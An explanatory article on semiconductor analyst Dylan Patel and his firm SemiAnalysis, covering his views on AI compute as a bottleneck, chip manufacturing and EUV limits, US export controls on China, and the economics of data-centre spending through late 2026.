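# Dylan Patel's public views on AI compute, scaling and the US-China race

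## Who Dylan Patel is and what a reader needs to know about AI chips

Dylan Patel is a semiconductor analyst who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis in 2020 and is its chief executive. The firm studies the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the data centres that house them. In long podcast interviews, at conferences and on X, Patel argues that computing power ("compute") sets the pace of AI progress, largely determines who profits from it, and will strongly influence whether the United States or China leads. He is not Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who has interviewed him several times.

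### From forum moderator to research firm

Patel has no degree in semiconductors. On a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in the episode *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, he said that he grew up in his parents' motel, got into hardware by opening up a broken Xbox 360, and at 12 began moderating online forums about phones and graphics chips. Many forum users preferred AMD's graphics chips because they were cheap for their speed. Patel was already arguing from profit margins, and replied that Nvidia got better performance out of a smaller chip and so earned more on each one.

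After university he spent two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm, and fell out with the firm over a bonus. In 2020 an opponent in an online argument published the name behind his anonymous account. He stopped posting for about three weeks, decided he didn't care, and on his 24th birthday started a blog under his own name with two posts.

Patel then did consulting work and spent several years traveling to 40 or more conferences a year. He understood perhaps a tenth of what he heard at his first specialist lithography meetings, and about half the next time. He also learned things there that research papers don't contain, such as which company quietly supplies which, or what a particular chemical costs. By mid-2026 the firm had about 90 staff, including many engineers and many former hedge-fund employees.

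### What SemiAnalysis sells and how it counts

The public part of the business is a newsletter, which has more than 318,000 subscribers according to SemiAnalysis' *Bridging the gap between business and the world's most important industry*. The firm also does consulting and sells data to institutions. Its catalogue, *The AI buildout, quantified*, lists fourteen "models" that a newsletter subscription doesn't include. These are large forecasting datasets, not AI models, and they cover AI chip shipments, memory, the output of chip factories, the installation of factory equipment, data centres and electricity.

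The data-centre dataset shows the method best. SemiAnalysis says its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 sites individually. Analysts first look for land purchases and permits in county records. They then use satellite images to follow construction, from grading, foundations and steel to the cooling plant and backup generators. From the size of the cooling plant and the number of generators, the firm estimates how much power the finished building is meant to draw. Utility filings and freedom-of-information requests show when the electricity arrives. Finally, the firm compares the total with its separate estimate of chip shipments. A mismatch means that one of the two estimates is wrong, or that there will soon be a shortage of chips or of powered buildings to put them in.

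Patel also uses purchases made years ahead as evidence. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, from March 2026, he interpreted part of Google's planned $180 billion of spending for the year as deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. His account of a deal between Google and the AI company Anthropic relies more on interpretation. In the third quarter of 2025, his firm saw planned production of Google's AI chip jump several times within six weeks. Patel concluded that Anthropic had negotiated for a large share of those chips before Google's leadership grasped what they were worth. His firm observed the jump, but he called his explanation "the narrative I've spun myself" from wafer orders and data-centre contracts. A reader should distinguish observation from interpretation in much of what he says.

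Outsiders cannot easily check SemiAnalysis's numbers. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts the SemiAnalysis dataset, which companies must buy, with that of the research group Epoch AI, which publishes its methodology. Dylan Patel also holds back paid data in interviews. He answered "Buy my data" when Dwarkesh Patel asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027.

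SemiAnalysis sometimes publishes how much its forecasts have changed. After several news outlets reported that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 were not going ahead, the firm replied that its year-end forecast for North American sites built by the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) had changed by only about 1% in six months. This suggests the forecast was stable but doesn't show whether it was accurate.

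### Clients and interests

In the March 2026 interview, Patel said that roughly 60% of his business came from industry (including AI labs, cloud companies, data-centre companies and chipmakers) and 40% of revenue from hedge funds. In *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn put the business's annual revenue above $100 million and described him as an investor as well as an analyst. When Sequoia's hosts raised the same revenue figure, he neither confirmed nor denied it.

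The firm gets information from these clients as well as income. Patel says hyperscalers regularly tell him that his figure for a competitor is impossibly high, and that the firm then has to persuade them with evidence, sometimes over six months or a year. Suppliers also talk to him. During a 2024 interview, he left to take a call from Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and when he returned he described it as background on the company's products and margins.

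They also give him a stake in how the market sees AI. His data is worth more as AI spending grows and becomes more contested, and many of the companies he assesses are customers or help him in other ways. Cloud and AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have contributed more than $50 million of hardware to InferenceX, the firm's public test of how efficiently different chips run AI models. There is now also an investment fund. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) records its filing with the US securities regulator on 29 July 2026, under exemptions that private funds use.

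The firm's *Compliance Polices* page requires staff to get approval for every personal trade and restricts trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities. The firm gives no buy or sell ratings. Those rules cover trading on its research, but the firm still has a commercial interest in AI being important.

It is less clear whether that interest pushes his numbers upward. A hedge fund that pays for an inflated forecast loses money on it, and Patel says nearly all his clients complain that his figures are too high. The one exception he names is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund. According to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), the firm also cut its estimates of AI chip spending in 2028–2030 by 28% to 41% in November 2026, only 11 days after its previous release.

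Patel's relations with Nvidia have been both friendly and strained. He told The Information, in *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, that the company once briefly barred him from its events because he had published some of what it was about to present. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised him by name on stage and showed InferenceX results that ranked Nvidia first. Several days later Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

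### Where he has set out his views

- October 2024: Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, with Jon Y of the semiconductor video channel Asianometry, on how chipmaking works and what China could do.
- December 2024: BG2, the podcast of the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner, on Nvidia and its competitors.
- February 2025: Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.
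- August 2025: the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).
- March 2026: Dwarkesh Patel's podcast again, on chips, memory and power as limits to growth.
- June 2026: Sequoia's *Training Data*, which Long Yue (龙玥), in *推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, dates to the 30th.
- 23 October 2026: the annual conference of CASPA, a Chinese American association of chip professionals, which Li Jia (李佳), in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, reported.

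On X, Patel mostly posts quick, short reactions to launches, earnings and rumours, in something like the tone of the forums he came from. He seldom shows the arithmetic behind a number there, so his interviews are the better record of his reasoning.

### From a chip design to a gigawatt

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs an enormous number of simple calculations at once. The most common type is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which Nvidia and AMD design. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. None of these four companies owns a chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

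TSMC makes the main processor in Nvidia's Rubin on its 3-nanometre process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The number is now more a label than a measurement, but a smaller number means a newer node, which fits more circuitry in the same area. The factory, or fab, builds the chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre, so customers have to reserve fab capacity early. Patel attributes Nvidia's large share of TSMC's 3 nm output partly to the company placing non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did.

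A wafer goes through thousands of steps that add material and strip it away. The critical step is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a machine projects ultraviolet light onto it using a mask, in effect a stencil for one layer. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks. Around 20 of them require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns, and the rest use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at $300–400 million each, and Patel estimates the ceiling on AI compute in 2030 from how many ASML can build.

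Making chips takes skill as well as machines. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath it, and engineers keep adjusting pressures, temperatures and chemicals to make the chips faster and more efficient and to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the 2024 interview, Patel and Jon Y described people who know one step, such as etching with a single acid, but very little about the finished chip. Much of this knowledge passes from teacher to apprentice, which helps explain why a rival can't simply copy a fab from its blueprints.

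The processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Li reported that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, said at the CASPA conference that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory of the same capacity. AI chips therefore compete with phones and laptops for the factory capacity used to make memory.

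Packaging brings the parts together. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. CoWoS was the industry's main bottleneck a couple of years before 2026. The base sits on a substrate, a small layered board that carries power and signals. By October 2026, Patel was naming substrates among the tightest constraints.

Finished packages go into servers, and servers go into racks. In Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a server linked eight GPUs at terabytes per second. Its successor, Blackwell, links 72 in a single rack. Connections between these groups of linked GPUs are far slower, so a bigger group makes it easier to run a very large model. Google instead links thousands of TPUs, but each connects directly to only six neighbours, so messages to any other chip must pass through the ones in between.

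A data centre holds the racks and supplies their power and cooling. Its owner may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud, which is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips. Tenants use the chips for training, which makes a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

Patel measures AI computing capacity in gigawatts of electricity, each roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In March 2026 he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts each, and he expected the United States to add around 20 during the year. According to figures in Li's report, a gigawatt of capacity cost about $40 billion to build in 2024 and more than $60 billion by October 2026.

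The gigawatt is a convenient unit because outsiders can observe power and use it to compare companies that use different chips. It works less well for comparisons across time because newer chips do much more per watt, so a gigawatt installed in 2026 provides far more compute than one installed in 2023.

### US chip controls on China, 2022–2026

Export controls cover both finished chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch government began blocking ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2019. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. It also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links that kept them just under the limits.

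In October 2023 the department dropped the test based on links and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. That ended sales of the H800. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with far less processing power than an H100 but more memory, which suits it to inference. In the 2024 interview Patel put legal shipments at more than a million a year. In December 2024 the department added HBM to the controls.

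Policy then changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying. On 8 December President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Blackwell, with 25% going to the US government. A formal rule followed in January 2026.

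By the end of 2026 that opening had largely closed. In mid-November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026), Washington tightened the rules again and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which had let them use the chips without importing them. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. The H20 and H200 are Hopper chips.

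## Why Patel thinks compute drives AI progress, and what he expects of AGI

In his case for compute, Patel puts more weight on the experiments before a model's big training run, and on people's use of the model afterwards, than on the run itself. On Fridman's podcast in February 2025, he gave the example of Meta, which had bought more than 400,000 GPUs and trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,000 of them, about 4%. He also said that, to some extent, training a model "does effectively nothing", because the economic and military effects come from running it.

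The percentage makes the Meta example look stronger than it is. Patel acknowledged that most of the other GPUs ran things like Instagram's video recommendations, so they were neither testing new language models nor running chatbots. Nathan Lambert, the other guest, put Meta's training clusters at the equivalent of 60,000 to 100,000 H100s, and 16,000 is a much larger share of that.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek fits the argument better. It reported using about 2,000 GPUs for the main training of its V3 model, while SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had about 50,000, which they divided among trading, research and test runs. Lambert similarly gave a rule of thumb that labs developing a notable new model use two to four times as much compute on experiments as on the final run. Patel contrasted this with 2022, when by his account OpenAI put all of its compute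 into GPT-4 for months.

### How AI companies divide their compute

In March 2026, Patel described three uses that compete for a lab's chips. Inference serves customers and brings in revenue. Development makes the next model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The third use is research, which tests ideas that might make later models better or cheaper.

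Patel thinks research should get the most compute. He argues that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls at least tenfold a year, and that much of this drop comes from research. At that rate, a result that takes $100 million of compute this year would take $10 million next year, so finding those improvements can be worth more than paying for a bigger training run now. Reaching a new frontier still costs as much as before, or more.

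Patel was describing what labs should do, but customer demand pushes them to put more compute into inference. In the same interview, he estimated that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts of inference capacity in 2026 to support its revenue growth, even if its research and training capacity stayed the same.

By August he thought the balance was changing. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he said that the two labs now earned far more from inference than the chips cost them, and could put the profit into training. According to Xu Chao's (许超) summary in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he also argued that labs were giving a smaller share of compute to outside customers and using most of their new capacity for their own next models, because they expected a higher return from that than from selling inference. If Patel is right, the labs are doing roughly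 what he advised in March. They don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders mostly have to rely on estimates like his.

### Why a smaller model can be the better choice

Dwarkesh Patel asked in March why models had grown so little since the original GPT-4, which had more than a trillion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). He had heard that the reason was memory. At one byte per parameter, a five-trillion-parameter model takes up five terabytes, and the working data for the requests it is handling might take up five more. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack has about 20 terabytes of memory, but Nvidia's earlier groups of linked GPUs had much less. Dylan Patel agreed that memory was part of the reason, but gave more weight to the time that reinforcement learning takes.

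An example with round numbers illustrates his argument. Suppose a one-trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 practice attempts to reach some level of skill, and each attempt uses one unit of compute, for a total of 1,000 units. Each attempt by a five-trillion-parameter model uses five units. If the larger model learns twice as much from each attempt, it needs only 500, but these use 2,500 units, so it takes 2.5 times as long on the same hardware. Even if the lab gave the smaller model 2,000 attempts, the larger one would still take 25% longer.

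The smaller model is then available sooner. Engineers can use it to write code and test ideas for its successor, and the lab can use the compute it saved for research. Both help the next model arrive sooner too. Patel thinks this compounding matters more than the extra ability of a larger model.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed numbers. He offered "two times" as a guess, and the result reverses if the larger model learns more than five times as much per attempt. The compute needed for each attempt may also not rise in proportion to model size, since many current models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. The example compares how quickly the two models improve and doesn't address how good the larger one could eventually become.

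Patel said the feedback loop favours smaller models on any hardware, but he called Google a partial exception. Google runs almost entirely on its own TPUs and can link thousands of them, so it can put a large model through reinforcement learning quickly. Anthropic, by contrast, has to work with several generations of chips from three designers. Patel said Google's Gemini Pro was larger than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Opus.

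### What chips contribute, and what they don't

Patel has said that better models contributed more to recent AI progress than either chips or software. When Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, suggested in mid-2026 that chips accounted for most of it, Patel "completely" disagreed. He said that DeepSeek's model ran about 30 times better on Blackwell, with the best-tuned software, than on Hopper. Over the same period, he said, the cost of a given quality of output had been falling about 60-fold every year, and the power needed for it about 40-fold. A 30-fold gain over roughly three years is only about threefold a year, so most of the fall must have come from better models and software.

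Even the 30-fold figure reflects more than raw chip speed. In March, when Patel put the gap at about 20-fold, he noted that Blackwell's advantage in calculations per second was only two- or threefold. Much of the rest comes from Blackwell's larger groups of linked GPUs. Companies split a large model across many chips (DeepSeek's own service used 160), and data moves roughly ten times faster within a linked group than between racks.

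The gap between Blackwell and Hopper also varies with how quickly users want their answers. In Patel's hypothetical example, the same hardware might produce 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for 100 patient users, or 250 a second for one user in a hurry. A single multiple comparing the two chips is therefore true only for a particular model at a particular speed.

Patel thinks the greatest gains come from designing the model, software and chip together. DeepSeek's V3 contains many "experts", which are sub-networks that each handle only some of the text, and DeepSeek chose their dimensions to suit Hopper. It designed V4's experts for Blackwell and for a chip made by China's Huawei. Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, although Patel considers TPUs excellent for models designed around them. He said that three separate twofold gains would multiply to an eightfold gain, but that co-design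 could make it 100-fold. The 100-fold figure is an illustration, and he gave no measurement to support it.

Co-design complicates Patel's habit of comparing labs by gigawatts, because a gigawatt is worth more to a lab when the chips suit its models. It is also risky because, according to Patel, people at the labs don't know what kind of model they will be building in a year. This is one reason he expects them to keep buying general-purpose GPUs alongside their own specialised designs.

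### AGI that few can afford to run

Fridman also asked Patel when AGI would arrive. Patel first asked for a definition, and said that in one sense it had almost happened already, because voters in India and Pakistan had received AI phone calls and believed they were talking to a politician. He then suggested that by 2027 or 2028 a person could reasonably call what AI can do AGI. Lambert and Fridman both said 2030 or later.

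Patel didn't expect the economy to change overnight at that point, because running such a system would cost too much. He compared this with 2023, when people expected chatbots to replace web search, but putting even the older GPT-3 behind every Google query was physically impossible. In early 2025 an ordinary ChatGPT answer cost cents, while OpenAI's o3 model needed $5 to $20 to solve one puzzle from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Patel expected that within three years AI would do much harder tasks for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of dollars each. He thought there wouldn't be enough chips or electricity to do them everywhere, so whoever controlled the compute would choose which tasks came first.

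Patel gave no new date in either the March 2026 interview or the Sequoia one. In March he said there was "some sense that we're in a fast takeoff", but he meant that AI revenue was compounding fast enough to affect economic growth. A few months later he told Sequoia that models were improving faster than they had six months or a year earlier, because they now helped write the software used to build their successors. He called this a "pseudo-recursive self-improvement loop" rather than "recursive self-improvement", which usually means AI systems improving themselves with little human help. He also accepted that current methods could stall. In August he added a constraint unrelated to chips, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models over safety concerns and that regulation might make them do so more often.

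The cost argument has held up less well than the dates, which were still in the future as of December 2026. In March 2026, Patel himself said the cost of a given level of performance was falling at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold annual fall, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost $100 in three years. Cost might delay the spread of any one ability for a few years, but it would be unlikely to be a lasting barrier.

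The 60-fold yearly fall he described to Sequoia would cut the cost of the same $100,000 task to under $1,700 after one year. Both rates are his own estimates, and the 60-fold one refers to the cost of reaching the same benchmark score. A benchmark question is much simpler than a month of office work, so the cost of long tasks may fall more slowly.

Patel argues that demand for compute grows faster than supply even as the cost of using AI falls. He told Sequoia that in the seven or eight months between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and its much stronger Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the amount of useful work AI could do had far more than doubled, while the world's compute hadn't doubled. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of another mid-2026 interview, an older model might need ten exchanges and 100,000 tokens for a task that a newer one finishes in one exchange and 25,000 tokens. After each upgrade, AI spending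 at his firm, SemiAnalysis, drops for about a week, then climbs past its old level as staff find new things to try. The firm's annual rate of spending on AI rose from under $100,000 in November 2025 to $11 million by mid-2026, for a team of about 90.

The mechanism is plausible, although one research firm full of AI enthusiasts isn't representative of the world economy. It also differs from Patel's argument in 2025, when he said that each task would cost too much. By 2026 he was saying that tasks get cheap and people want more of them than the available chips can handle. He told Sequoia that the shortage lasts only while useful work grows faster than compute, and that it would ease if models stopped improving.

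### Could better ideas replace more compute?

The strongest opposing view is based on Patel's own figures. If models and software have contributed more than chips, ideas may matter more than hardware, and AI systems that produce good research ideas could speed up progress with roughly the compute labs already have.

Patel thinks ideas and compute can't easily be separated. Researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Better ideas also make existing chips more useful. An H100 can produce more and better output with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4. So algorithmic progress gives labs a reason to want more compute. This is a good explanation of why demand for chips stays high, but it doesn't show whether research would slow much if the supply of chips stopped growing.

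The main question is whether extra research talent can make up for a lack of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, researchers and compute can substitute for each other, so a large supply of AI researchers could get around a chip shortage. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, which means a realistic experiment needs more compute, the two became complements, and additional researchers would mostly wait for chips. The answer depends on how often an idea that works in a small test also works at full scale, which the records of four companies can't show very well.

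Patel told Sequoia that models are now so good at coding that labs can use them to help write the software that fits a model to a particular chip. Faster software lets labs run more experiments on the same hardware, so some research could speed up without new chips. But AI's help with this engineering doesn't show that it can pick the research ideas worth testing.

The labs' choices suggest that they don't expect ideas to replace compute. If Xu's summary is right, they are putting most of their new capacity into their next models even though they expect those models to help with research. A lab that thought better ideas could replace chips would have less reason to give up revenue this way. But labs also compete with each other, and each may want more compute than its rivals even if the field as a whole could advance quickly without it.

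## How much compute can be built, and whether the spending pays

Patel thinks ASML's EUV machines will limit how much compute the labs can get by the end of the decade. In March 2026 he predicted that the tightest bottleneck would move down the supply chain until it reached these machines in 2028 or 2029. He then estimated how many gigawatts of AI chips the world's EUV machines could print in a year.

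### The EUV calculation

One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 3 nm wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers average about five passes each, which brings the total to roughly 2 million.

A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes around 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines one year, which Patel rounded to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion.

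The world's fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel said ASML could make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and a little over 100 a year by 2030 even if its suppliers expanded aggressively. That gives about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

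The 200 gigawatts is an upper bound, and Patel acknowledged that AI wouldn't get every machine. If phones, PCs and ordinary servers took half the EUV capacity, the limit would be 100 gigawatts. The 700 machines also include those ASML would ship during 2030, which take customers many months to install. Without them, the limit is about 170 gigawatts.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Patel ignored improvements in machine speed to keep the calculation simple, although he mentioned that ASML was raising its light source's power from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the roughly 430 machines added from 2026 to 2030 processed 50% more wafers an hour than the older ones, the limit would rise to about 260 gigawatts.

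Memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes, and the industry hopes to reduce that share by stacking memory cells in many layers (3D DRAM). Even if memory used no EUV, the limit would rise only to around 340 gigawatts. Patel expects 3D DRAM at the end of the decade or early in the next, and fabs would need extensive re-equipping first, so 3D DRAM probably won't change the limit much by 2030.

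Dwarkesh Patel suggested going back to 7 nm chips, which fabs can make with older DUV machines, and guessed that this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel thought it could happen if compute became valuable enough. But he argued that the chips would be much worse than their calculation speed implied, because a model would have to be spread over more of them and data moves slowly between chips. His main evidence was the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell. This is weak evidence here because, as he said, both generations use the same process node. Much of the gain came from networking and design, and he accepted that some of it would carry over to a new 7 nm chip.

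The gigawatt is also an awkward unit for this ceiling, because EUV machines limit the number of wafers, and the power drawn per wafer can change. AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimetre. Patel said designers could double that and get perhaps 20% more performance. The same wafers would then count as twice as many gigawatts.

Patel says ASML and its suppliers haven't tried to expand very fast because they don't expect demand on this scale, and that they couldn't expand quickly even if they tried. The machine's mirrors come from Carl Zeiss, where he guessed that fewer than 1,000 people do this work, and the whole supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers. Large advance orders could give these companies a reason to try, and he suggested that someone offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines.

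A late expansion wouldn't help much by 2030, though. If ASML made 200 machines that year instead of 100, the limit would rise by only about 14%, because most of the machines in use would have been made earlier. The estimate of the limit is therefore more reliable than the guess about ASML's 2030 output.

### Why power looks easier than fabs and memory

Patel described power as an earlier bottleneck, but he expects companies to get around it by paying more. Only three manufacturers make the most efficient gas turbines, so data-centre builders also install smaller turbines, ship engines, piston engines and fuel cells on site. His firm was tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. By his figures, doubling the price of electricity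 would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

The US grid also keeps spare capacity for the hottest days of summer. Patel estimated that batteries and power plants that run only at peak times could free about 20% of the roughly 1,000-gigawatt grid, though he said the regulation would be difficult. He was more worried about the number of workers needed. About 5,000 people were building a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and at that rate 100 gigawatts would require around 400,000. He expects that number to fall as Asian factories ship large sections of data centres already assembled.

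Fabs have fewer substitutes. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. They started again when prices recovered, but Patel expected little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, he said, a shortage of clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) would limit memory production more than a shortage of EUV machines. In October, Li reported, Patel added that Japan's substrate makers were expanding cautiously, which limited output of both AI chips and ordinary processors.

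Ordinary memory is a poor replacement for HBM. A stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 13 millimetres of a chip's edge. Standard DDR5 memory delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

That leaves phones and PCs as the main source of extra memory for AI. Patel estimated that the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone had risen in price from about $50 to $150. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins and can absorb less of the increase. In March he therefore said worldwide phone sales might fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

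By mid-2026, Patel was saying that shipments by makers of cheap and mid-range phones had already fallen 40%, according to Wallstreetcn. This fits his March forecast because he describes those phones as most of the market, but both figures are his own. If phone sales fall less than he expects, less memory will become available for AI.

### Does an old chip keep its value?

SemiAnalysis forecast that the four hyperscalers would together spend about $600 billion on capex in 2026. Patel put the total across the supply chain at around $1 trillion. A gigawatt of compute rented for $10–13 billion a year at the time. It cost $50 billion to build, so the owner needed four to five years of rent to recover that, before paying for electricity and staff.

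So how long the chips stay useful matters a great deal. According to Patel, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argues that an AI chip loses its value within three years. Cloud companies spread the chips' cost over a longer period in their accounts. If Burry is right, they are understating their yearly costs and reporting too much profit.

Patel argued that older AI chips can hold their value because Nvidia can't make as many new ones as people want. Customers therefore pay according to what an old chip can earn, and better models have increased that. He had seen AI labs sign two- to three-year deals for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. If Nvidia could meet demand, he said, old chips would lose value as new ones arrived. Every two years Nvidia roughly triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50% to 100%, so an H100 that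 rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 in 2026, when Blackwell is plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, when Rubin is.

His cost figure of $1.40 an hour assumes that the chip works for five years and is then worthless. He described the gross margin on a deal at $1.90 to $2 as about 35%, but gross margin normally means profit as a share of the price, which is lower here. The 35% matches only the profit at $1.90 divided by the cost. Recovering the same total cost in three years would raise the hourly cost to about $2.33.

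| Rent per hour | Margin over five years | Margin over three years |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | 26% | −23% |
| $2.00 | 30% | −17% |
| $2.40 | 42% | 3% |

The three-year column is somewhat too pessimistic, because an owner who retires a chip early also stops paying for its power and maintenance. Still, at $2 an hour, assuming a chip lasts three years instead of five turns a healthy profit into a loss.

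So far, rents for Hopper chips have been consistent with Patel's argument. In late November 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) put the market rent for an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, at $6.53 an hour. SpaceX was offering some for about $5, more than twice the $2.40 that had impressed Patel in March. But this doesn't show that chips bought in 2026 will hold their value as well, because his argument depends on new chips staying scarce.

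### Who has earned money so far

Patel's best evidence that customers will pay for all this compute is Anthropic's finances. In mid-2026 he said the company had positive free cash flow in the second quarter, meaning it had money left over after its running costs and investments. He put its annualised revenue above $50 billion and its gross margin above 70%. None of these figures comes from audited accounts.

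If they are right, he overestimated Anthropic's needs in March. He estimated that it would need four more gigawatts for inference, assuming that $60 billion of extra revenue would require $40 billion of compute. At a 70% margin, the compute for that revenue would cost at most $18 billion, which is less than two gigawatts at his figure of $10 billion per gigawatt per year.

Anthropic also rents much of its compute from the companies that built the data centres, which had a harder year than Anthropic did. Anthropic's cash flow shows that a leading lab can cover its bills, but not that those companies will recover their money.

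At the October conference, Patel said that companies other than the hyperscalers were taking on nearly half of the construction demand. Most of them could borrow only if a large customer had promised to rent the compute for years. Even if that customer was Anthropic or OpenAI, lenders might want 13% to 15% interest a year. A year or two earlier, he said, a cloud company could usually borrow if it paid a high enough rate.

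If an owner borrowed the full $60 billion cost of a gigawatt at 15%, interest would be $9 billion a year, most of the $10–13 billion annual rent figure from March. Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst on the same panel, mentioned estimates of up to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt rented out on short contracts. That would easily cover the interest, but he questioned how long such prices could last.

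Nvidia has started to help finance data centres. Patel said that in some projects Nvidia agrees to rent a cluster at a price that leaves the cloud company with almost no profit. If the cloud company finds a customer who will pay more, Nvidia takes a share of the revenue. This gets data centres built, but Nvidia also carries some of the risk that demand for its own chips will be lower than expected.

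Patel saw some benefit in tighter credit, because in past booms companies in the supply chain had ordered two or three times what they needed. He said even the hyperscalers couldn't raise capex above $2 trillion or $2.5 trillion in 2027.

### The November 2026 forecast cut

Three weeks later SemiAnalysis lowered its own forecasts of worldwide spending on AI accelerators. The forecasts are in its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, one of its paid datasets, so the public figures come from other people's summaries. The fullest summary, by 456X Semi-AI, dates the revision to 13 November.

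| Year | New forecast | Cut from previous forecast | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | almost none | not given |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

Spending is forecast to almost stop growing in 2029 but still more than double between 2026 and 2030. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, from another research firm, Creative Strategies, gave a higher near-term forecast of $720 billion for 2027.

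SemiAnalysis gave three reasons, according to 456X Semi-AI. The leading AI labs added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, so the firm lowered its estimate of the compute they could afford. Lenders and investors had become more cautious. The US midterm elections also delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data centres due in late 2027 and early 2028, though SemiAnalysis gave this less weight. When Patel discussed the power problem in March, he emphasised engines and turbines and treated local opposition and permits as fairly easy to get around.

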